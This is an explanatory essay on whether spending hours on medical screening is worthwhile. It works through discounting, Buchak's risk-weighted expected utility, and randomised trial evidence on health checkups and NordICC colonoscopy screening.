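The patient spends the 899 hours now and gets the four years at the end of life. If the disease would have killed a 50-year-old at 75, the wait is 25 years. Economists account for this delay by discounting, or reducing a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 3%, a common rate in health economics, an hour 25 years away counts as 1 ÷ 1.03²⁵, or 0.48, of an hour today, so the 876 hours shrink to about 420. At 1.5% they shrink to about 600, and at 5% to about 260.

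It is debatable whether people should discount their own lives at all. People discount money partly because it earns interest, which hours do not. A careful estimate of four years gained already allows for the chance that the patient dies before 75, so discounting for that chance would count it twice. The remaining reasons to discount are a preference for having good things sooner and the likelihood that an hour at 50 is healthier than an hour at 77. A quality weight accounts for health more directly. If each extra year counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, the 876 hours become 701.

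Either adjustment overturns the 899-hour conclusion, but neither changes whether a one-hour test is worthwhile. That test would stop being worth an hour only if the patient discounted the future at 31% a year or more. Hardly anyone would defend such a rate, but present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs, can make people act on a given day as if they used it.

### What an hour out of a full week costs

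The calculation treats all good hours as equal. People who discussed Alexander's post online criticized this for opposite reasons. Some argued that time at the clinic replaces the least valuable hours of the week. A person who has to give up an hour skips a television programme or takes sick leave but still goes to weddings and graduations, whereas a person who dies misses those too. On this view, an hour at the clinic is a smaller loss than an average good hour, so the patient should accept more than 876 hours of testing. The patient can also read in the waiting room. If an hour at the clinic keeps half its usual value, the limit doubles to 1,752 hours.

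Others replied that small interruptions use up more time than they last. One person complained that a two-minute phone call can spoil the two or three hours before it, because there is no point in starting anything serious. Appointments also involve travel and waiting, which is why Alexander allows three hours for a one-hour MRI. But travel time doesn't refute the 899-hour argument, because its limit is on hours, not visits. At three hours each, the patient should by that argument accept about 300 visits, or one weekday in three.

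Both sides can be right, because the first hour that someone gives up in a week matters less to them than the fifth. Suppose losing the first hour is as bad as losing 0.5 average good hours, and that the figure is 1 for the second hour, 1.5 for the third, 2 for the fourth and 2.5 for the fifth. Giving up five hours a week is then as bad as losing 7.5 average ones. At that pace, the 899 hours of scanning equal a loss of about 1,350 average hours, far more than the 876 that the patient gains. At one hour a week the loss would be only 450, but the scanning would take more than 17 years. These figures are invented, but under any similar pattern Alexander's daily schedule takes more time from the patient than it is worth, while a single visit takes little. A three-hour visit would equal a loss of three average hours.

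### Other diseases and better uses of the time

If a rational person should spend 899 hours on testing for cancer, they should seemingly spend as much on heart disease, stroke and every other cause of death, until they have no time left to live. That would be miserable, but the arithmetic is consistent. Ten such procedures would take 8,990 hours, which is about two years' worth of good hours, and would add two years of life on average, so together they would break even, just as each does alone.

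A related complaint is that someone cured of cancer may be hit by a bus the next day. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that ignores other causes of death. Alexander stipulates four years, and if that figure already accounts for those causes, it doesn't need to be reduced further.

A better objection is that the patient could use the time for something else, such as exercise or nutritious cooking, which Alexander himself mentions. Suppose an hour of exercise adds two good hours of later life (another invented figure). Then 438 hours of exercise would add 876 hours, as much as the whole course of scans, and nobody who could still benefit from more exercise should spend more than 438 hours on the scans. In general, the limit is 876 divided by the number of good hours that the best alternative adds per hour spent on it.

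This may be the most convincing argument against the 899-hour conclusion. It requires no theory of time preference, only one healthy habit that adds more than an hour of life for each hour spent on it. It doesn't count against the one-hour test, because the alternative would have to add 876 hours of life per hour, far more than exercise does. It also applies only to people who would spend the time on the healthy habit. For someone who would otherwise watch television, the comparison shows that exercise should come first, but not that the test is a poor use of an hour.

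### Counting a small chance for less than its size

Alexander's calculation assumes that a 5% chance of four years is worth exactly a twentieth of four certain years. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person can value it differently. The orthodox view, expected utility theory, is the familiar expected-value sum with each outcome measured by its utility, or how much the person values it. Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds the person's attitude to risk. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each step up from there, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

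*value = worst outcome + r(chance of at least the next outcome) × (step up to it) + r(chance of at least the one after) × (step up to that) + …*

If *r(p) = p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r(p) = p²*, an unlikely improvement gets a weight much smaller than its probability. Buchak's example is a choice between a dull but stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that could be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with chances of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. Expected utility slightly favours the start-up, 4.01 to 4. With *p²*, the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or 3.10, well below the stable job's 4.

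Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that John Quiggin proposed the formula in 1982 to describe how people choose, before Buchak used it to say how they may rationally choose. Buchak argues that pursuing one's goals sensibly requires giving every possible improvement some weight, but doesn't require that weight to be proportional to the improvement's probability.

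Squaring a 5% chance gives 0.25%, which reduces the gain from 0.2 years to 0.01 years, or 44 good hours. That would still easily justify a one-hour test, but not 899 hours of scans.

However, the formula ranks whole outcomes from the worst upwards, so the answer depends on what would happen to the patient without the scan. The 44-hour figure is right for someone who will certainly die at 80 without the scan and has a 5% chance of reaching 84 with it. Alexander's wording better fits a patient who has a 5% chance of carrying a disease that would kill them at 80, and who would otherwise live to 84. Without the scan, this patient has a 95% chance of the four extra years, which the formula squares to 90.25%, so the 5% risk of losing them counts as 9.75%. If the scan always catches the disease, it works like insurance, and this patient should accept about 1,700 hours of testing.

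Most patients are somewhere in between. If a scan raises the chance of living through a four-year period from 50% to 55%, the formula gives about 920 hours, close to the ordinary calculation. Squaring favours tests for diseases that kill people early and counts against tests that give a few more years to people who have already outlived most others, but it provides no general reason to refuse the 899 hours.

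Defenders of expected utility theory doubt that the extra function is needed. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A defender could naturally try to do this by describing the outcomes more fully, for instance by including the frustration of three wasted years in the outcome where the scans find nothing. Buchak denies that risk-weighting is just expected utility with more complicated outcomes.

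The standard evidence for Buchak's view is the Allais paradox, which Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* using a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. In a common version, people choose between a certain million dollars and a lottery that pays nothing on 1, five million on 2 to 11, and a million on 12 to 100. Most take the certain million. If both options are then changed to pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people switch to the lottery. Expected utility theory forbids the switch because both options changed in the same way. Ahmed remarks that what most people do may have no bearing on what is rational, and Alexander takes a similar view of people who skip exercise.

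### Tests with much smaller chances

No ordinary screening test gives a healthy person close to a 5% chance of four extra years. The invented test gave each of 10,000 people a 1-in-500 chance of eight extra years, which averages 70 good hours per person before subtracting harms. The table shows how many hours each offer is worth when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | 5% chance of 4 years | 1-in-500 chance of 8 years |
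|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 876 hours | 70 hours |
| 3% discount over 25 years | 418 hours | 33 hours |
| Extra years count at 0.8 | 701 hours | 56 hours |
| Another use returns 2 hours per hour | 438 hours | 35 hours |
| Chance squared, test adds years to a certain lifespan | 44 hours | 8 minutes |
| Chance squared, test removes a risk of losing years | 1,708 hours | 140 hours |

Applying discounting, the quality weight and the alternative use together leaves 167 hours for the large chance and 13 for the small one, so a three-hour visit is still worthwhile in both cases. Squaring a small chance of gain is the only assumption that makes an ordinary test not worth an hour. Under that rule, even Alexander's MRI, with its 1-in-125 chance of four extra years, would be worth about one good hour, while the appointments take six.

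A cautious person's decision about a real test can therefore depend on whether the test is more like insurance or a lottery ticket. A test for a cancer that kills at 65 is more like insurance, because the victims lose years that most people get, while a test for a cancer that kills at 90 is more like a lottery ticket.

### Small gambles repeated over a lifetime

Even someone who sees each test as a lottery ticket will be offered many of them, and a series of gambles can be much safer than a single one. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin toss that would either win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take 100 such tosses. A hundred tosses gain $5,000 on average and lose money less than one time in 200.

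Samuelson thought the colleague was being inconsistent. Accepting two tosses means accepting one and then deciding whether to accept another. Someone who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they might reach along the way should refuse the second. That leaves only the first, which they would also refuse. The same reasoning rules out three tosses, or 100. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked to divide the risk instead of adding to it, by taking 100 tosses at $2 against $1, because anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough.

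The proof relies on a strong assumption, that the person would refuse the toss at every level of wealth they could reach. Wilkinson points out in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that only a narrow class of utility functions makes people equally cautious however much they have already won or lost. With most others, a long enough series of tosses becomes acceptable. Consistently refusing small bets also has absurd consequences. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, cites a result by Rabin and Thaler about people who maximise expected utility. If they would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 however wealthy they are, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum.

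Buchak's theory can make sense of the colleague's choices. Using *p²*, Thoma values one toss at −$25 and 100 tosses at $4,004.56, and finds that any series of three or more is worth taking. But Thoma then uses this result to object to the theory, because everyone already faces a long series of small gambles, such as whether to take an unreliable train or try an unpredictable restaurant. Under Buchak's theory, people who plan for the whole series and keep to the plan should accept nearly all of the favourable gambles, which is roughly what expected utility theory recommends.

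The argument also applies to health, where ignoring small chances is a bad policy even by a cautious person's own standards. Suppose a person gets 50 offers over a lifetime, each taking one good hour and giving a separate 1% chance of an extra year, which contains 4,380 good hours. A cautious person who squares the chance values each offer at 0.44 hours, so they refuse it. But all 50 together give a 39% chance of at least one extra year, and the same person would value the package at about 720 hours, far more than the 50 hours it takes. Refusing the offers one by one loses about 2,140 good hours on average, or nearly half a year.

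Wilkinson shows that repetition doesn't always have this effect. In one of his examples, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone who squares the chance prefers the certain cure if the choice comes up once, but the gamble if it comes up at least 11 times. Someone who raises the chance to the fourth power needs 55 repetitions to prefer the gamble, and someone who raises it to the fifth power needs more than 1,000. People also remain cautious despite repetition when the stakes are very high or when they are near the end of their lives. An 80-year-old woman deciding about a last mammogram, for example, has few later gambles to combine it with.

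A person can also reasonably stay cautious when the gamble and the safe option have the same expected value, however often the choice comes up. The 899-hour course of scans is almost exactly such a case, since it adds about as many hours on average as it takes. Fifty such courses would take more than ten years' worth of good hours, for an average gain of ten years.

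## The routine checkup and whether skipping it costs anything

In the 899-hour argument on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the yearly checkup as his example of irrational neglect. He says about half of people skip it, although it probably does nearly as much good as his imaginary scan, which adds 1,752 hours to the average life. If he is right, half the population is turning down an excellent trade. He gives no source for either claim, and a reader who hadn't been for a checkup in at least ten years asked him to provide a source.

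### How many people go

Americans report getting routine checkups more often than Alexander assumes. In a 2024 telephone survey of adults in 49 states and Washington, DC, the national median for seeing a doctor for a routine checkup in the past year was 79.2%, according to Lee (2025), in *Health Status Among Minnesota Adults, 2024*. A national interview survey produced slightly higher figures, 84.5% in 2019 and 82.9% in 2022. Alba, Zheng and Wadhera (2024), in *Changes in Health Care Access and Preventive Health Screenings*, attribute the decline to a drop during the pandemic that had not fully reversed.

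Young people get checkups much less often than older people. In Minnesota, more than 90% of people over 65 reported a recent checkup, compared with fewer than two thirds of those under 45. In a poll that HealthDay (2026) reported, 29% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had no regular doctor, and only 47% of those who had one had been for a checkup in the past year.

Other counts are closer to Alexander's half. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays for an "annual wellness visit". The consulting firm Wakely (2024) reports that 40% of people in traditional Medicare had one in 2022, while CMS's *2022 Use of Preventive Care Services Among Medicare Beneficiaries PUF* (2025) gives 60% for all beneficiaries living outside institutions. Both figures are lower than the survey figures for older people, probably because a wellness visit is one specific service, while survey respondents may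 count any appointment they made while feeling well.

The surveys also don't show how many people go every year. If everyone had an independent 79% chance of going each year, only 31% would go five years in a row. In reality, some people always go and some never do, so the share who go all five years is probably higher, and half is plausible.

Several countries don't offer routine yearly checkups, which is some reason to doubt that skipping one is foolish. Readers from Britain and the Netherlands told Astral Codex Ten that yearly checkups aren't customary there. One described a woman who moved from Singapore to the Netherlands and asked her new doctor for the usual annual tests. The doctor replied that they might as well skip the tests, since the advice afterward would be to sleep and exercise more. *Predictors of all-cause mortality among 514,866 participants* reports that South Korea's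 national insurer does provide a general checkup, but every two years.

Alexander also allows only an hour for the visit, but with travel and waiting, three hours is more realistic, as for his MRI. American law requires private insurers to cover the checkup itself in full, but a blood test or a question about a sore knee can lead to a separate bill. *Cost Sharing Incurred During Preventive Wellness Visits* (Albert, Sadownik and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on insurance claims, that 40% of adults' preventive visits in Massachusetts in 2023 led to some charge. Among patients of all ages who were charged, the average was about $75.

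### What happened when researchers offered checkups at random

Unlike whole-body MRI, checkups have been tested in a large body of randomised trials that counted deaths. Krogsbøll, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche reviewed these trials in 2019 in Cochrane's *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality*. They looked for trials that offered adults tests for more than one disease or risk factor in more than one organ system, and compared everyone who was offered the tests with everyone who was not. They found 17 such trials, 15 of which reported results on 251,891 people.

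The risk ratio in the table is the share of the invited group that had the outcome, divided by the share of the uninvited group that did. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Deaths or cases | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 11 | 233,298 | 21,535 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
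| Death from cancer | 8 | 139,290 | 3,663 | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.12 |
| Death from heart and circulatory disease | 9 | 170,227 | 6,237 | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |
| Coronary heart disease, fatal or not | 4 | 164,881 | 10,325 | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.03 |
| Stroke, fatal or not | 3 | 107,421 | 4,543 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.17 |

Krogsbøll and colleagues concluded that general health checks are unlikely to be beneficial. They suggest that family doctors already spot many high-risk patients during visits for other reasons, and that the people most at risk may ignore invitations to a check or the advice that follows.

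Two years later, another review in *JAMA*, *General Health Checks in Adult Primary Care* by Liss, Uchida and colleagues, also found no clear effect on deaths. But checkups were associated with more diagnoses of chronic disease, better control of risk factors such as blood pressure, and more use of preventive services, including cancer screening.

The newest review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), updates an earlier one and covers 56 studies, including 13 randomised trials that reported deaths. Ten of the 13 found no significant reduction in deaths in the general population. A Danish trial in the town of Ebeltoft found a mortality ratio of 0.93 after about 25 years, but with only 3,464 people its confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.16. In DanMONICA, another Danish trial, with 17,845 people, the invited group was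 offered up to three checks. After 30 years, that group had as much heart disease as the comparison group and 14% more strokes.

The trials with better results mostly involved older people or people at high risk. In Senior Health Watch, an American trial of 4,195 older people, 8% of those offered preventive visits died within two years, against 11% of those who got usual care. In the Danish VIVA trial of 50,156 men, those assigned to screening for vascular disease also died at a slightly but significantly lower rate than the unscreened group. Cochrane excluded trials of geriatric care, so its average is weak evidence about people in their late seventies.

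Many of the trials are decades old. In *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Disease-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, Corey Fogleman, an editor at *American Family Physician*, objects that most took place outside North America and before modern cancer screening and cholesterol treatment. A checkup today can lead to better drugs than one in 1975 could. But doctors now also give those drugs to people who never come for a checkup, so the difference between people who get checkups and people who don't could have shrunk as easily as grown.

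The CDC still tells Americans that regular checkups can reduce disease and premature death. It counts recommended vaccinations and screening tests as part of a checkup, and some of these are supported by good trials of their own. Someone who gets them separately already gets much of that benefit.

### Why people who go for checkups live longer

Studies that simply compare people who get checkups with people who skip them make checkups look far more beneficial. In a Chinese study of 625,279 older adults that Wang and colleagues describe, people who had regular checkups died at 0.44 times the rate of those who did not. If the checkups caused this difference, they would be among the most effective interventions in medicine.

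Self-selection can produce the same figure even if the checkup does nothing. Suppose researchers invite 2,000 people to such a checkup and 200 of them die, as many as in an uninvited group of the same size. Half of those invited attend. If 61 of the 1,000 attenders and 139 of the 1,000 non-attenders die, the attenders' death rate is 0.44 times that of the non-attenders. The attenders might smoke less, earn more or take their pills more reliably, and some of the non-attenders may already be too ill to travel.

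There is a hint of this in the Chinese figures, where the ratio for deaths from heart and circulatory disease was also 0.44. A checkup that worked by finding high blood pressure and cholesterol should prevent those deaths more than deaths from other causes. When every kind of death falls by the same amount, the more likely explanation is that healthier people went for checkups.

The results for smoking and drinking also differ by study design. Wang and colleagues found no effect of checkups on either habit in seven of eight randomised trials, but in all five non-randomised studies, people who had checkups smoked or drank less. People who have already given up cigarettes may just be more willing to see a doctor.

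*Screening*, a paper on analysing trials of invitations, recommends testing for bias directly by comparing the people who declined with the uninvited group. Neither group had the checkup, so any difference in their death rates comes from who chose to decline. In the invented example, 13.9% of the decliners die, compared with 10% of the uninvited, which reveals the bias. The Chinese study could not use this test because it had no randomly chosen uninvited group.

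*Predictors of all-cause mortality among 514,866 participants* points out that similar Korean and Taiwanese studies also favour checkups, and that the trials mostly covered people of European descent in rich countries. The true effect may well differ in East Asia, but finding out would require a trial there, because more studies of people who attend checkups would repeat the same bias on a larger scale.

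### What the trials leave open

Going to a checkup is a small burden, so even a small benefit could justify it. The trials' finding of no effect counts against going only if they could have detected a benefit that small.

About 9.2% of the people in the Cochrane trials died. A risk ratio of 0.97, at the favourable end of the interval, would lower that by 3%, or 0.28 percentage points, which is about one death delayed for every 360 people invited. If each delayed death adds ten years of life (an assumption, since the trials didn't measure it), the average gain is 0.0028 × 10 years, or about 240 hours per person invited. A ratio of 1.03, at the other end of the interval, would mean an equal loss.

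| Risk ratio | Deaths per 1,000 people invited | Hours of life per person invited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 20 fewer | +1,752 (Alexander's imaginary scan) |
| 0.97 | 2.8 fewer | +240 |
| 0.993 | 0.7 fewer | +60 |
| 1.00 | no change | 0 |
| 1.03 | 2.8 more | −240 |

Ten years of checkups must add about 60 hours to a life, the figure in the table, to make up for the time they take. Ten visits at three hours each take 30 good hours, and Alexander counts only half of all hours as good. A gain of 60 hours corresponds to a fall in deaths of less than 1%, which is well inside the interval. Researchers would need about 16 times as much data, or nearly four million people, to distinguish that from no effect.

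Checkups could also do harm. Researchers who ran DanMONICA linked its extra strokes to overdiagnosis, overtreatment or the psychological effects of the results. In Inter99, a third Danish trial, women in areas where many people took part were 32% more likely to die within ten years than women in the comparison group. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this increase, and with so many trials and outcomes, a few alarming results will appear by chance. In A Healthy Future, an American trial of older people, 9.8% of the group offered preventive care died, against 8.2% of the others. However, a later analysis traced much of the difference to patients who had used the visits to refuse life-prolonging treatment.

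These figures measure the effect of being invited to a checkup, and many of those invited did not attend. *Self-rated health and chronic inflammation are related and independently associated with hospitalization* reports that 6,784 of the 13,016 people invited to Inter99 agreed to take part. If about half also attended in the other trials, and the checkup had no effect on those who did not attend, the most favourable figure doubles to about 480 hours per attender.

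That is still only slightly more than a quarter of 1,752 hours, so a checkup of the kind these trials offered does much less good than Alexander's scan. He may have meant a lifetime of checkups. To reach 1,752 hours, forty yearly visits would have to add about 44 hours each. The trials, most of which offered one visit or a few, can't rule that out, but their best estimate of the gain is zero, so they don't make it likely either.

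Economic models can roughly estimate effects too small for a trial to detect by adding up the expected benefits of earlier diagnosis and treatment. Wang and colleagues found two whose results differ widely. A British model estimated a gain of 0.05 QALYs per person, or about 440 hours, at £900 per QALY. An Australian one estimated 0.008 QALYs for men and 0.003 for women, or 70 and 26 hours. The same halving leaves 35 and 13 good hours, enough to justify eleven three-hour visits for a man and four for a woman. The Australian model put the cost at about AU$42,000 per QALY for men and AU$134,000 for women, both above the cost-effectiveness threshold of AU$28,000.

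The British estimate is close to the highest that is consistent with the trials, so the Australian ones seem safer to use. On those numbers, a healthy 30-year-old who skips this year's checkup loses a few hours of life at most and saves an afternoon. The case is different for a 55-year-old who has not seen a doctor for a decade, because people in the trials who weren't invited to checkups still got ordinary care, including the occasional blood pressure reading when they came in with a cough. Someone who avoids doctors altogether misses that too, and the trials don't show how much harm that does. A blood pressure cuff from a pharmacy might make up for much of it, provided the person acts on a bad reading.

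Hours of life may also be the wrong measure for some people. Wang and colleagues found that nine of eleven studies reported small improvements in outcomes such as quality of life or satisfaction with care. Even a checkup that adds no time to someone's life can help them if they sleep better after a clean result, or hurt them if they dread the appointment.

### Whether extra medical care improves health at all

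The checkup trials are consistent with the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued for years that the last part of what rich countries spend on medicine buys almost no health, and that people buy it partly to show they care. In a passage that readers quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that "we could cut U.S. medical spending in half without substantial net health costs". He accepts that some treatments help, but argues that others do harm through errors and side effects. When people get more or less care for reasons such as price, he claims, the amounts of helpful and harmful care change roughly equally.

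Hanson's main evidence comes from experiments with insurance. Between 1974 and 1982, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned families to plans that ranged from free care to paying most of their own bills up to a yearly limit. Families who had to pay used about 30% less care, and on average their health was about the same. There were exceptions, notably that free care lowered blood pressure among poor people who had high blood pressure. Hanson extends the 30% to a half because the United States spends much more than other countries with no obvious gain in health.

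In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. About two years later, researchers found that people who gained coverage used more care, had less depression and faced fewer crippling medical bills. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

In a 2024 reply, Alexander takes Hanson's real position to be that medicine doesn't work, and argues that trials of particular treatments show that many do. According to a reader's summary on Astral Codex Ten, he did not dispute that the United States could halve its medical spending with little visible effect on life expectancy, but objected that this depends on which half is cut. The same discussion included a comparison with a trial that handed out vouchers for gun insurance. Such a trial might find no effect on health, but that wouldn't mean getting shot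 is harmless.

The comparison works because insurance affects treatment only indirectly. Suppose insurance leads five more people in every 100 to take a drug that lowers their blood pressure by 10 points. The group's average falls by half a point, which an experiment with a few thousand people will probably miss, even though the drug works well for all five. In a much larger experiment, the US tax authority sent letters to 3.9 million randomly chosen households without insurance. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin found that the letters raised coverage and reduced deaths among middle-aged adults.

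Some of Alexander's readers answered Hanson by pointing to appendicitis and type 1 diabetes, which kill most people without treatment and few with it. Others replied that hospitals treat a burst appendix whether or not the patient has insurance, so such cases weren't part of the difference the experiments measured. That seems right, and it means the experiments are evidence only about the care people add when it becomes cheaper, such as a checkup for someone who feels well.

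The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can tell in advance which care is worthless. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Hanson says that medical consensus doesn't identify enough marginal care to cut spending in half. He suggests that patients ask themselves, among other things, whether they would pay for a treatment themselves if insurance did not cover it. An American who would not pay $75 for a checkup could take that as a reason to skip it. But patients are poor judges of which care is worthless. Albert and colleagues cite substantial evidence that people who face charges cut back on valuable and worthless care alike, so someone put off by the bill may give up a useful blood pressure reading along with uninformative tests.

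## Colonoscopy and the people who were invited but did not come

Colonoscopy trials, like the checkup trials, include people who were invited but did not come. In the first randomised trial to report the test's long-term effects, 58% of the people invited did not have a colonoscopy, so the benefit per person tested is more than twice the benefit per person invited.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor can remove polyps, small growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps over many years, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it early.

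### What one invitation achieved in 13 years

Between 2009 and 2014, researchers in the Nordic-European Initiative on Colorectal Cancer (NordICC) trial drew men and women aged 55 to 64 from population registers in Poland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They invited a randomly chosen third to a single colonoscopy and left the rest to ordinary care. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and colleagues, 2026) gives the 13-year results for 84,583 of these people, leaving out the Dutch participants because of legal restrictions on their data.

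Of the 28,217 people invited, 11,841 (42%) had the colonoscopy. Attendance ranged from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*.

| Outcome over 13 years | Invited | Not invited | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 1.46% | 1.80% | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
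| Death from bowel cancer | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88 | 0.68 to 1.08 |
| Death from any cause | 16.30% | 16.34% | 1.00 | |

The difference in bowel cancer risk is 0.34 percentage points, or one cancer avoided for every 294 invitations. The trial's first report, *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022), found one avoided for every 455 invitations after ten years. The number of invitations per cancer avoided fell with longer follow-up because removing a polyp prevents a cancer that would have appeared years later. At first the test adds diagnoses, since it finds cancers that people already have, and the invited group's advantage began to emerge only after six years.

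Most screening tests raise the number of cancer diagnoses because of overdiagnosis. Here the number fell, so screening prevented more cancers than it overdiagnosed. Immediate harms were rare. About 1 in 790 people who had the test bled seriously after a doctor removed a polyp, and nobody suffered a perforated bowel or died from the screening within 30 days.

The result for deaths is much less clear. The planners assumed that colonoscopy would halve deaths from bowel cancer and that half of the people invited would come, which would cut deaths in the invited group by 25%, according to HCPLive's *NordICC* (2026). They also expected 0.82% of the uninvited group to die of bowel cancer, but only 0.47% did, probably because treatment has improved. At that death rate and with 42% attendance, halving the attenders' risk would have prevented only about 28 deaths among the 28,217 people invited. The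 confidence interval includes both that result and no effect.

Aasma Shaukat, a gastroenterologist at New York University, says the trial needs longer follow-up. But in *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in the The Lancet*, the investigators' own institution, Oslo University Hospital, sees little support for the hope that a reduction in deaths will still appear. The investigators argue that preventing cancer might be reason enough to screen, even without a lower risk of dying. Shaukat asks how many procedures it takes to avert one death. The trial's best estimates imply about 700 colonoscopies, or 1,700 invitations, though neither figure is reliable while the effect on deaths is so uncertain.

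### The effect of the letter and the effect of the test

The ratio of 0.81 comes from an intention-to-screen analysis, which compares everyone invited with everyone not invited. A health ministry can use it to predict the effect of inviting similar people. Someone who has already been invited and is deciding whether to go needs the per-protocol estimate, which measures the effect of having the colonoscopy. NordICC puts that ratio at 0.55, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.81.

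Comparing the people who came with the people who didn't would risk the same self-selection bias as in the checkup studies. The investigators instead used the random invitation as an instrumental variable, which means they assumed it affected health only by changing who took the test. The invitation lowered the risk of cancer by 0.34 percentage points in the whole invited group. If all of that came from the 42% who attended, their risk must have fallen by 0.34 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.8 from the uninvited group's 1.80% leaves 1.00%, which is about 55% of the original risk.

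This calculation attributes every effect of the invitation letter to colonoscopy. If the letter led some people who stayed away to give up smoking, the estimate is too favourable. Colonoscopies in the uninvited group would bias it in the opposite direction. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* (Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister, 2025) cites surveys suggesting that 20% to 40% of people of this age in these countries have had a colonoscopy in the past ten years. The trial's investigators say that registers in Norway and Poland show hardly any screening outside the trial. Both may be right, because doctors also use colonoscopy to investigate symptoms.

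Applying the 0.55 to everyone also assumes that the people who stayed away would gain as many percentage points from a colonoscopy, on average, as the people who came. Statisticians call this assumption additive homogeneity. It might not hold if the two groups had different risks to begin with.

In the trial, about 250 of the 16,376 people who ignored the invitation developed bowel cancer, or 1.5%, compared with 1.6% of the uninvited group. The difference is small enough to be chance, so this rough comparison gives no sign of strong self-selection. These percentages are simple shares of each group, and are lower than the 13-year risks because follow-up was shorter for some people.

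Evidence from other trials also supports dividing by attendance. Angrist and Hull (2023), in *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials*, compared 17 sites in five randomised trials of bowel screening. The effect of an invitation varied widely from site to site, but the estimated effect of the test itself was consistent, as one would expect if attendance explained most of the variation. If the NordICC estimate applies equally in each country, it takes about 205 invitations to avoid one cancer at Norway's level of attendance and 380 at Poland's.

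The choice of method affects the estimates for deaths more than those for cancer itself. The investigators' main per-protocol analysis at ten years adjusted for age, sex, country and length of follow-up, and suggested that colonoscopy halved deaths from bowel cancer. In *Effect of colonoscopy screening on risks of colorectal cancer and related death*, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the instrumental variable instead and found a reduction of only 21% to 29%, depending on the assumptions, with intervals that included no effect. Their estimates of the reduction in cancer itself were steadier, at 35% to 41%. The apparent halving of deaths may partly reflect unmeasured differences between attenders and non-attenders, so it is a poor basis for a decision.

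Brenner and colleagues argue that NordICC understates the benefit of colonoscopy. They calculate that delays in recording cases could have halved the apparent effect at ten years. European cancer registers typically take about two years to record a case of bowel cancer, and late in the trial more of the unrecorded cases would belong to the uninvited group. The later data give this explanation little support. Between the two reports, recorded cancers rose by 116 in the invited group and by 290 in the uninvited group, which had twice as many people. That is a 20% reduction, close to the 18% at ten years, although the new cases should have included many of the cases recorded late.

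For someone deciding whether to go, the per-protocol estimate means a 1-in-125 chance that going will prevent bowel cancer within 13 years. Men start from a higher risk than women, so applying the same 45% reduction to each sex gives about 1 in 100 for men and 1 in 155 for women.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the test takes 15 hours, including the laxatives the day before, and that avoiding bowel cancer is worth one QALY even to a person who would have survived it. The expected gain is 1/125 of a year, or 35 good hours, so the test is worth the time even if it saves no lives. A person who used 294 by mistake would expect to gain just under 15 hours and see no reason to go.

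### Whether screening tests make people live longer

In NordICC, the share of people who died of any cause was almost the same in both groups. The meta-analysis by Bretthauer and colleagues, several of whom also ran NordICC, pooled 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million participants and found the same pattern for most other screening tests. Sigmoidoscopy, in the table, is a shorter version of colonoscopy that examines only the lower part of the bowel.

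| Test | Follow-up, years | Ratio of deaths from any cause | Days of life gained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy | 15 | 0.98 | 110 | 0 to 274 |
| CT scans of smokers' lungs | 10 | 0.97 | 107 | −286 to 430 |
| Colonoscopy | 10 | 0.99 | 37 | −146 to 146 |
| PSA | 10 | 0.99 | 37 | −37 to 73 |
| Mammography | 13 | 1.00 | 0 | −190 to 237 |
| Stool blood test, yearly | 15 | 1.00 | 0 | −164 to 110 |
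| Stool blood test, every two years | 15 | 1.00 | 0 | −55 to 55 |

Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests save lives by extending them, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy. They suggest two reasons a test might prevent cancer deaths without lengthening the average life. The test's harms, such as surgical complications, may kill other people, or the people it saves from cancer may soon die of something else, since smoking and obesity cause heart disease as well as cancer. They want promoters of screening to stop relying on the claim that it saves lives, but they don't recommend abandoning screening.

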